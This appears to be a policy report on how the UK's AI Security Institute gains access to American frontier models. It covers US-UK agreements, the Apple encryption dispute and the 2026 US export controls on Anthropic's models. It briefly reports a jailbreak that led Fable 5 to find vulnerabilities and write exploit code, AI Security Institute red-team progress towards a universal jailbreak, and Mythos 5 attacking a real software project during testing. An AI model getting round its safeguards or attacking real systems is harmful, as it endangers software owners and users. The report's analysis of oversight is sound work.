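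In July 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, and during the test the model attacked a real software project. AISI did not need the weights for this, because a developer can switch off such safeguards on its own servers.

AISI has most likely never held the weights of a closed model. None of the published accounts of these tests describes it receiving its own copy. That is reasonably good evidence that it received none in 2024, because the two technical reports describe the institutes' methods in detail. The evidence is weaker for later years, because less about them is public, and a developer might transfer weights secretly for classified work.

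### New names and a changed mandate

The American institute dropped "Safety" from its name a few months after AISI did. On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk quoted Lutnick as complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Carvao (2025) thought the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards but shifted the emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

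CAISI still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it also represents American interests abroad. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". AISI's closest partner therefore has instructions to oppose some kinds of foreign regulation, and American officials could easily decide that these include a British access notice.

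The longer name on that page is the third the centre has had. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre's news items still use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

### The 2025 technology agreement

On 18 September 2025, the two governments signed a broader memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. A short passage in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* gives the institutes a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work towards best practices in measuring models and setting standards for them, improve understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. In *President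 Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the White House said the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership.

The passage does not mention joint tests before release or the broad sharing of information that the institutes had planned in 2024. But the governments wrote that they did not intend to alter existing agreements, so the 2024 memorandum presumably continued alongside the new one. Elsewhere in the deal, they promised to promote exports of American and British chips, data centres and models. An official might cite this promise as support for sending a model to AISI, though it more naturally refers to selling AI products to customers.

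The governments stated that the deal is not legally binding and that cooperation must comply with national law. Either side can end it by giving notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. The governments also made the deal depend on trade policy by agreeing that it would become operative "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, their wider trade agreement.

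British newspapers reported in December 2025 that the United States had suspended work on the technology deal because it was unhappy with the trade talks, in which it wanted concessions on matters such as food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. If AISI's access had depended on the deal, these disputes could have put it at risk, even though they had nothing to do with testing AI models.

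### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

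These agreements let the American government test models before and after release. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the government can take part.

It is not publicly known whether the agreements restrict what developers may share with foreign governments. The announcement does not mention foreign governments, whereas NIST named AISI as a partner when it announced the first agreements in August 2024. The omission may reflect a cooler attitude to Britain or a different emphasis in a press release.

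Later events suggest that the agreements contain no general ban. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 in July 2026, two months after the announcement. The White House's September request to OpenAI and Anthropic would also have been largely unnecessary if both companies had already promised to keep new models from AISI. Narrower restrictions are quite possible, such as a rule that forbids a developer to tell AISI how a model performed in a classified American test but still lets AISI test that model.

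CAISI may also have less control over these decisions than its name on the agreements suggests. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. The same report said that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. One was Sean Cairncross, head of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which reportedly made the September request. Good relations between British and American testers would only help so much if White House officials decided when AISI could see a model.

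### Does the partnership give Britain a claim on access?

The documents do not support a legal claim that the United States has already agreed to let Britain examine American models. According to the 2024 summary, the institutes intend to share information with each other, but neither government promises to supply a model or to make a company supply one. Developers did not sign either intergovernmental memorandum. The American institute gets models through its own agreements with companies, and these give AISI no right to the same models.

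The argument has more force in diplomacy. British officials could fairly ask CAISI for test results, or for an explanation when it stops sharing them, since both governments said they wanted a common approach to testing. They could also ask it to encourage developers to give AISI earlier access. They would have a much weaker case for requesting weights, because neither the 2024 summary nor the 2025 deal mentions them, and the institutes carried out their best-known joint work without exchanging any.

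### Would compulsion damage it?

Neither the 2024 summary nor the 2025 deal requires Britain to keep access voluntary as a condition of cooperation. The institutes agreed to share information in accordance with national laws, and Parliament can change Britain's laws. OpenAI's memorandum with the British government likewise does not rule out binding agreements. The closest the texts come to an objection is a plan in the 2025 deal to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", which is too vague to rule out an access notice.

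The partnership is vulnerable because the United States could easily withdraw. It could end the 2025 deal without giving a reason, and CAISI could share less under the 2024 memorandum without breaking any legal duty. CAISI has been instructed to resist burdensome foreign regulation, which would give it grounds to do so. Developers might also cooperate less. A company that now gives AISI an early model and help from its engineers might respond to a notice by supplying only what the law required, on the last permitted day.

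How likely this is would depend on what the notice required. American officials would have much less to object to if a company could comply through hosted access, perhaps in a joint test with CAISI, than if it had to send a custody copy to London. Britain would also have to weigh the possible damage against the access it can expect without issuing a notice. The September 2026 request interrupted AISI's access even though Britain had not compelled any developer to provide it.

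## The 2025 dispute over Britain's encryption notice to Apple

In January 2025, the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, reportedly ordered Apple to limit how it protects customers' data. In August, after months of pressure, the US government announced that Britain had backed down. Britain then reportedly issued a narrower order, which Apple is still challenging in court. Britain has never ordered an American company to hand over an AI model. The Apple dispute is the nearest precedent for an access notice, because American officials treated a secret British legal demand as a threat to US security.

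### The notice and Apple's response

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs surveillance by British police and intelligence agencies. Section 253 lets a minister give a communications or online company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to build or keep the means to help the authorities later. An agency that wants a particular person's data must still serve a separate warrant or other lawful demand.

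Ministers can serve a notice on a foreign company if people in Britain use its services, and the company may then have to change systems that serve customers everywhere. Caroline Wilson Palow, legal director of the campaign group Privacy International, explained this to American lawmakers at a hearing in June 2025 (House Judiciary Committee, *Foreign Influence on American's Data Through the CLOUD Act*, 2025). A company that receives a notice may not reveal it without the government's permission. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve each notice, although Wyden and Biggs (2025), a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman, wrote that notices do not require a judge's approval.

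The order to Apple concerned iCloud, the company's online storage service. Apple normally encrypts what customers store there but keeps the keys in its own data centres, so it can decrypt a suspect's backup when the law requires. Customers who turn on the optional Advanced Data Protection feature keep the keys to most of their data on their own devices, so Apple cannot read that data. Press reports quoted in the letter from Wyden and Biggs described a demand for a "blanket capability" to access encrypted files. A court filing described access to the communications and metadata of iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

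In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and told existing users they would eventually have to turn it off. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, suggests that this was effectively compliance. Without the feature, Apple holds its British customers' keys and can answer a warrant. But withdrawing it in one country would not have satisfied a worldwide order, since customers elsewhere could still use it to keep Apple from reading their data. Gregory Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, told the House hearing that Britain wanted Apple to withdraw the feature everywhere or weaken it.

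*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that Apple says it has never built a "backdoor or master key" to any of its products and never will. After the tribunal ruled in November 2026, the government responded to Martin that judges can authorise a search of a criminal's home or post, and that online data should be no different. It added that it never has direct access to a company's systems. Critics object mostly on technical grounds. Wilson Palow told the hearing that effective end-to-end encryption cannot include a way in for a third party, because criminals and hostile states can exploit the same opening.

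### Objections in Washington

*The Washington Post* revealed the order on 7 February 2025, and Wyden and Biggs wrote to Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, six days later. They pointed out that Apple uses the same encryption software in every market, so a weakness built for Britain would also affect American phones, including those of government staff. They cited Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American phone companies' wiretapping systems. They wanted Gabbard to give Britain an ultimatum and, if it refused to back down, to reconsider intelligence sharing, from which Britain gains far more than the United States does.

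Gabbard replied by letter on 25 February (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2025). Neither Britain nor Apple had told her about the order before the press reported it. She wrote that forcing a company to open Americans' encrypted data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy and would create a weakness that hostile states could exploit. She had asked agencies including the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency for their views, and had told government lawyers to examine what the demand meant for a data access agreement between the two countries. President Trump compared Britain's conduct to China's.

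Other members of Congress raised the dispute with the Justice Department. Representative Lofgren's office (2025) published a letter asking whether Britain had breached the terms or the spirit of the data access agreement. In April two senior House Republicans, Jim Jordan and Biggs, asked the attorney general to end the agreement and negotiate a new one, as The Star's *Two US lawmakers urge White House to end UK data treaty* (2025) reported.

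### The CLOUD Act agreement as leverage

The two governments signed that agreement in 2019 under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. US law had generally barred American providers from giving the contents of users' communications directly to foreign governments, so British investigators had to go through the US authorities, which was often slow. The agreement took effect in October 2022 and lets British authorities send orders directly to providers. Its text, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* (2019), requires each order to concern a serious crime and target a specific account, person or device. Britain may not use the agreement to target US citizens, permanent residents or anyone located in the United States.

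Britain issued the Apple notice under its own Act and did not need this agreement to do so, and Article 11 leaves each country's other legal powers untouched. Gabbard stressed in her letter that Britain may not use the agreement to demand Americans' data, but a breach would have been difficult to show because the notice demanded a capability rather than any particular person's files. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, explained the connection better. He said the notice was separate from the agreement but only worthwhile because of it, since Britain would use the agreement to collect the data that Apple could now decrypt.

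Suspending the agreement would have hurt Britain much more than the United States. By October 2024 Britain had made 20,142 requests under it, according to Lawfare, almost all under the Investigatory Powers Act and mostly for wiretaps. Nojeim told the hearing that the United States had made 63.

The US government had two ways to use this advantage. Under Article 12.3, either side can bar the other from invoking the agreement for a stated category of orders if talks fail to settle a concern about how the agreement works. Under Article 17, either side can end the whole agreement on one month's notice without giving a reason. Nojeim wanted the Justice Department to use Article 12.3 immediately for orders to any provider that had received a notice like Apple's, and to threaten termination unless Britain publicly withdrew. Richard Salgado, a former Google lawyer, suggested making Britain's retreat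 a condition of staying in the agreement. Both also asked Congress to refuse such agreements to countries that impose notices of this kind.

The US government seems never to have used either article, and it announced no finding that Britain had breached the agreement. Raskin complained in June that the Justice Department had done nothing. The department's *CLOUD Act Resources* page still lists the agreement. The possibility of suspension may well have influenced British ministers, but the public evidence points more directly to pressure from the White House.

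### Britain's retreat and the narrower notice

On 20 July 2025 the *Financial Times* quoted an official in Britain's technology department as saying that the dispute had greatly annoyed Vice President JD Vance and that the Home Office would have to back down. Daskal (2025), in *The U.K.’s Decryption Order, the CLOUD Act, and Recommended Next Steps*, credited Vance, Gabbard and members of both parties in Congress. The quotation and several later reports appear in a judgment of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears complaints about surveillance (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

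Gabbard announced on 19 August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to the encrypted data of American citizens. Her wording did not rule out a new order covering only people in Britain. In a statement to the news site Nextgov/FCW, also carried by Defense One (2025), Wyden welcomed the retreat if it was true but said the details of any agreement were extremely important.

On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, the month in which the two governments signed their technology agreement. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new order applied only to British users. Two senior British figures told the *Financial Times* that the Trump administration was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw its demand. If they were right, American officials had objected mainly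 to the earlier order's effect on Americans and would accept a British power over British customers. But the two figures were anonymous, and the government has never published either order.

Apple challenged the British government in the tribunal in early 2025. The Home Office wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the judges refused in April. Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and others brought their own case soon afterwards. The judges later dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, which fits the reports that Britain had withdrawn the first notice. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

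Some members of Congress continued to object to the secrecy. In a letter to the tribunal dated 11 September 2026 and published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson complained that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. They considered it wholly inappropriate for a foreign government to decide which branch of the American government an American company could speak to.

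On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. It inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind earlier press reports, and concluded that criminals and hostile states would therefore learn little from official confirmation. But it accepted that publishing the notice's content would damage national security. It has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Two days after the ruling, new users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection.

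### Tariffs, warnings to companies and visas

The Apple dispute was part of a wider American campaign against foreign technology rules. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, Trump told the US trade representative to consider reopening investigations into the digital services taxes of Britain and five other countries. Britain's is a 2% levy on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The investigations fall under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair. Trump also asked in the memorandum whether British or EU rules led American companies to restrict free speech.

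On 25 August, a week after Gabbard's announcement about Apple, Trump threatened new tariffs on all countries with digital taxes or regulations that discriminated against American companies. He also threatened to restrict exports of American chips and other protected technology. He did not name Britain, but he was treating export controls as a way to punish foreign regulation. An American official angry about an access notice could use the same controls to withhold the model.

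The United States imposed tariffs on Britain in 2025, including a general rate of 10% on most goods, for reasons other than British technology rules. The trade deal announced in May left Britain's digital services tax in place. Britain came closest to a penalty for those rules in December, when the United States reportedly suspended work on the technology agreement, partly because of that tax. The same month, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies if the EU did not change its treatment of American ones.

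The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, put pressure on the companies themselves. On 21 August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen of them, including Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. He warned that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy a foreign government could be an unfair or deceptive practice, particularly if a company had promised its customers strong encryption. He named Britain's Investigatory Powers Act and Online Safety Act. The letters brought no charges, but on Ferguson's reading a company that obeyed a British notice might break American law.

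The United States did use visa restrictions, though not against British ministers or officials. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a policy of refusing visas to foreign officials who censored Americans. In December the State Department applied it to five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the EU's rules for online platforms. The others led groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation, and two of them, Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford, were British. Refusing visas to civil servants who signed an access notice would be a considerable escalation, but Rubio's policy was aimed at officials.

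### Would a demand for weights meet the same resistance?

American officials would have a stronger legal tool against a demand for weights than they had in Apple's case. In a letter published in July 2026, Senator Wyden noted that US law does not explicitly prohibit American companies from secretly helping foreign governments to spy on Americans. Apart from the FTC's untested theory, Apple could cite no obvious American ban on weakening its encryption, and the US government relied on political pressure, which took about six months to work. If Britain demanded weights, BIS could make the transfer unlawful almost at once by sending the developer an is-informed letter.

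A dispute over weights would also be harder to settle by narrowing the demand. Britain reportedly limited its second order to British users, which was possible because Apple can treat accounts differently by country. A weights file cannot be divided this way, because the same file serves customers in Leeds and Ohio, and a custody copy contains all of it. The nearest equivalent to the narrower Apple notice would be hosted access, perhaps only to models that the AI company offers in Britain.

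The value of the weights also makes resistance more likely. Britain asked Apple for a way to read its users' files, not for anything Apple sells, whereas weights are a developer's most valuable property and the US government increasingly regards the best models as strategic assets. Wyden and Biggs cited the Salt Typhoon hack to argue that systems built for lawful access attract spies, and American officials could make much the same argument about a store of weights in London.

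A safety test, however, does not require anyone's private messages. The Apple order angered people who rarely agree, including civil liberties groups and Republicans close to Trump, because it affected the privacy and constitutional rights of ordinary Americans. A notice that let AISI test whether a model could help with biological weapons would threaten neither. The developer would object, and some officials would support the developer, but Congress might show much less interest than it did in the Apple order. American agencies could benefit from the results, as they did from the joint tests of 2024. Britain could further reduce privacy concerns by excluding customers' conversations and account records from the notice.

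The CLOUD Act agreement would also be a poor fit for a dispute over weights. It covers communications, data that a provider stores or processes for users, and related account information, not a company's own model. Article 12.3 deals with disputes about how the agreement works, so American officials could hardly use it to punish a demand for weights. They could still threaten to end the agreement under Article 17. Ending it would be a severe response to a request for model testing, because it would also cut off British investigations into terrorism and child abuse in which American agencies may have an interest.

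Britain could not easily use its existing surveillance powers to get weights. Wyden (2025) reported an assurance from the British embassy that the Investigatory Powers Act cannot force an American company to copy existing data from the United States to Britain. That assurance seems clearly to cover weights on a server in California, although it was given in an exchange about customers' data and an embassy's reading of the law does not bind a court. A minister who wanted a custody copy would almost certainly need a new law, which Parliament would have to debate in public.

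A notice demanding a custody copy would probably meet faster and firmer resistance than the first Apple order did, while one that a company could satisfy with hosted access would probably meet less. Secrecy could increase resistance to either kind of notice. Neither Britain nor Apple had told Gabbard about the order before the press reported it, and members of Congress were still protesting about the gag 19 months after her letter. A gag on a notice for weights could also stop the company from obeying American law, because a developer that needs an export licence has to tell BIS what it wants to send, to whom and why.

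By withdrawing a feature in Britain, Apple also regained the keys to British customers' data, which gave the Home Office at least part of what it wanted. An AI developer would not have that option. If it withdrew its model from Britain, AISI would have nothing to test, and the developer might still have to hand over the weights if the notice covered unreleased models.

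## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, ten months after Britain backed down in the Apple dispute, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The restriction lasted 18 days and was not a response to anything Britain had done. But it applied to people who used the models over the internet as well as to anyone who might receive the weights. On that reading of the law, Britain could need American permission even to test a model remotely.

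### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides this using classified tests. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

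The order does not mention allied governments. If AISI counts as one of the other trusted partners, a developer that follows the framework could show a new model to American agencies a month before showing it to British ones.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. This limits only what that section authorises, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Commerce's power over exports comes from the 2018 Act, so the order did not prevent Commerce from requiring a licence ten days later, although the June letter fit poorly with the spirit of a voluntary scheme. The letter also gave major developers a strong reason to take part in the voluntary framework. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, notes that such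 a framework leaves gaps if they decline.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) dates Mythos 5 to April, but seems to have confused it with an earlier Mythos model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work under Project Glasswing. Officials cared about a jailbreak of a consumer product because someone who completely defeated Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos.

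Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered it to stop exporting both models to any destination and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

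HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no deadline, and five senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) that the directive took effect immediately. HSF Kramer and the senators could both be right if the directive applied at once but officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to carry it out. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not cover.

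### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Mayer Brown, the letter also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. It did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

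Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, although the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

Anthropic also promised to give American officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, supply computing power for their research, and share its reports on misuse with the government before publishing them. It made no similar commitments to Britain in that announcement. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the American government to extend Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. American officials therefore kept some influence over which foreign organisations received the model,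 even without a licence requirement.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While negotiating with Anthropic, the administration got a similar result from OpenAI without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the White House's ONCD and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

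OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI had been discussing the model with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown, but the June letter probably made the request harder to refuse, because OpenAI had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor's product.

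### The two legal grounds

Lutnick based the first letter on two provisions. One is the section of the 2018 Act on emerging and foundational technologies, which allows Commerce to set "interim controls" on technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The Act requires interagency consultation and a public notice process before the government identifies such a technology. In a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it thought skipping it was allowed.

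Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave part of an answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That explains how BIS issues letters in general, but it does not show that Commerce can control an emerging technology without first identifying it as one. The word "interim" suggests that Congress expected Commerce to act before finishing a full rule, but perhaps not before taking the earlier steps.

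The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding such a risk. But Lutnick used a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Just Security notes that Commerce more often uses is-informed letters for a specific trade, such as semiconductor exports to China.

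Commerce could reply that only a worldwide requirement would work, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from London under a false name. This is a fair practical point, but it is too broad as a reading of the regulation, because by the same reasoning BIS could require a licence for foreign use of almost any American online service with a military application.

Lawyers also questioned whether the EAR control models. The AI Diffusion Rule covered weights, but Lutnick's letter named the models. Technology under the EAR must be needed for some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify one. The regulations list "models" among their examples of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly did not refer to AI.

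### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even if the EAR cover a model, Commerce can require a licence only for exporting, re-exporting or transferring it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, is the fullest public analysis of whether hosted access counts as any of these. Lutnick's letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals. But someone in London who sends a prompt to a server in Oregon receives only an answer, not the model's weights, design or source code.

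The essay's argument on release relies on BIS's explanations. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it wrote that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access" that does not reveal the technology. BIS's older cloud opinions support this reading. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, went further after reading the letter. Gizmodo quotes him as writing that the letter was so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", because using a model through an interface is not an export. On his view, Anthropic could have left both models running.

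According to the essay, Commerce's best reply is to argue that supplying a model's answers amounts to releasing the model, if enough answers allow a rival to build an imitation. In this technique, called distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a second model, which acquires some of the first one's abilities. Anthropic had warned that Chinese laboratories were doing this to its models.

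The essay answers this by comparing models to ordinary programs. A skilled engineer can sometimes, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. If that possibility does not make handing over object code a release of source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a chatbot a release of the model. The comparison seems right for ordinary use but is less convincing for a customer who sends millions of carefully designed prompts. Commerce might have found a narrower restriction on such customers easier to defend.

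Commerce also has a problem with the EAR's exclusion for published material. The essay suggests that Anthropic might have argued that the exclusion covered Fable 5 because the model was already widely disseminated software. Commerce could have objected that the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy. It could hardly have pressed that objection far, though, because its own case depended on treating use of the model as equivalent to receiving it. Anthropic's argument would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only a few organisations could use.

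The essay also discusses the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop another controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. It does not support the June letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without identifying any controlled items that their answers might help someone make. But it fits the older cloud opinions, in which BIS warned that an online service might still export technology, and it could matter a good deal to British testers, who deliberately ask models for dangerous information.

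### The government's case

The administration's policy argument was stronger than its legal one. Export controls on weights are meant to keep certain abilities from hostile users, and a hosted model gives users those abilities without giving them the weights. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. If a control stopped foreign spies from copying the weights but let them use the model freely, much of the danger would remain.

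British testers had also given some reason for concern. The Stack reported that on 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, the head of AISI's red team, which attacks models' safeguards to find weaknesses, posted that the team had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak". A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful abilities, whereas Amazon's technique unblocked only a narrow range. Anthropic maintained that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with the red team having made progress towards one.

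Kessler told the House hearing that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a congresswoman asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said assessing models was CAISI's job. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could still have considered the remaining risk too high, but Commerce has not published the assessment.

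Anthropic's evidence about the Amazon report weakens the case for an emergency. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Restricting Fable 5 would therefore not have kept this ability from anyone. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and its tests covered only the reported technique, not what a more determined attacker might have found. Still, Commerce did not restrict the other models, and it has not publicly explained why it treated them differently.

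Some observers suspected other motives. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blacklisted Anthropic on national security grounds after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The blacklisting and the reported approval made the decision look arbitrary, but they don't show that Lutnick acted in bad faith.

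Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process, but that these controls had not followed one. The five senators accepted that officials may have been responding to real security concerns, but worried that customers and allies who could lose an American model without notice would turn to Chinese ones. They noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on the US trade blacklist had roughly doubled after the suspension. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and warned that it undercut global safety and governance.

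### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated rather than sued, so the legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5. Legion filed suit in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, asked the judge to vacate the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other statutes, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use to impose sanctions. The emergency powers law forbids the government to restrict "informational materials", and Legion contended that the model's output qualifies.

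Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling on the merits appears to have followed. American courts usually dismiss a case when the order it concerns is no longer in force. They make an exception for government actions that are likely to recur but end too quickly for a court to review, and Legion might have invoked that exception. For now, BIS could send another letter on the same grounds without contradicting a court ruling.

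### Congress and the November chip rule

Congress was already considering whether to give BIS power over remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, five months before the letter. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The bill's sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres, but the text the House passed covers more than that.

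The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction from another location over a network. A summary on Congress Docket shows no limit to particular countries, so the bill would let BIS require a licence before a British official used a controlled model remotely. The Senate version covers only people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025). The choice between the two texts would matter a great deal to AISI, but it has attracted little attention in a debate mostly about China.

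The bill also counts against the June letter. Dave McCormick, the Republican senator who introduced the Senate version with Ron Wyden, said that when bad actors train AI on American chips remotely, BIS "has no authority to require a license" under current law, as quoted in MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount*. Mayer Brown draws the same inference from the bill's existence. The inference is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already has, and a court would give more weight to the 2018 Act than to a bill that has not become law. But the government would find it awkward to explain why so many members of Congress had voted for a power Commerce already had.

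BIS was more cautious in the chip rule that came into force on 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Despite its title, the rule mainly controls the shipment of chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips do arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, its leading model in 2023, would reach it.

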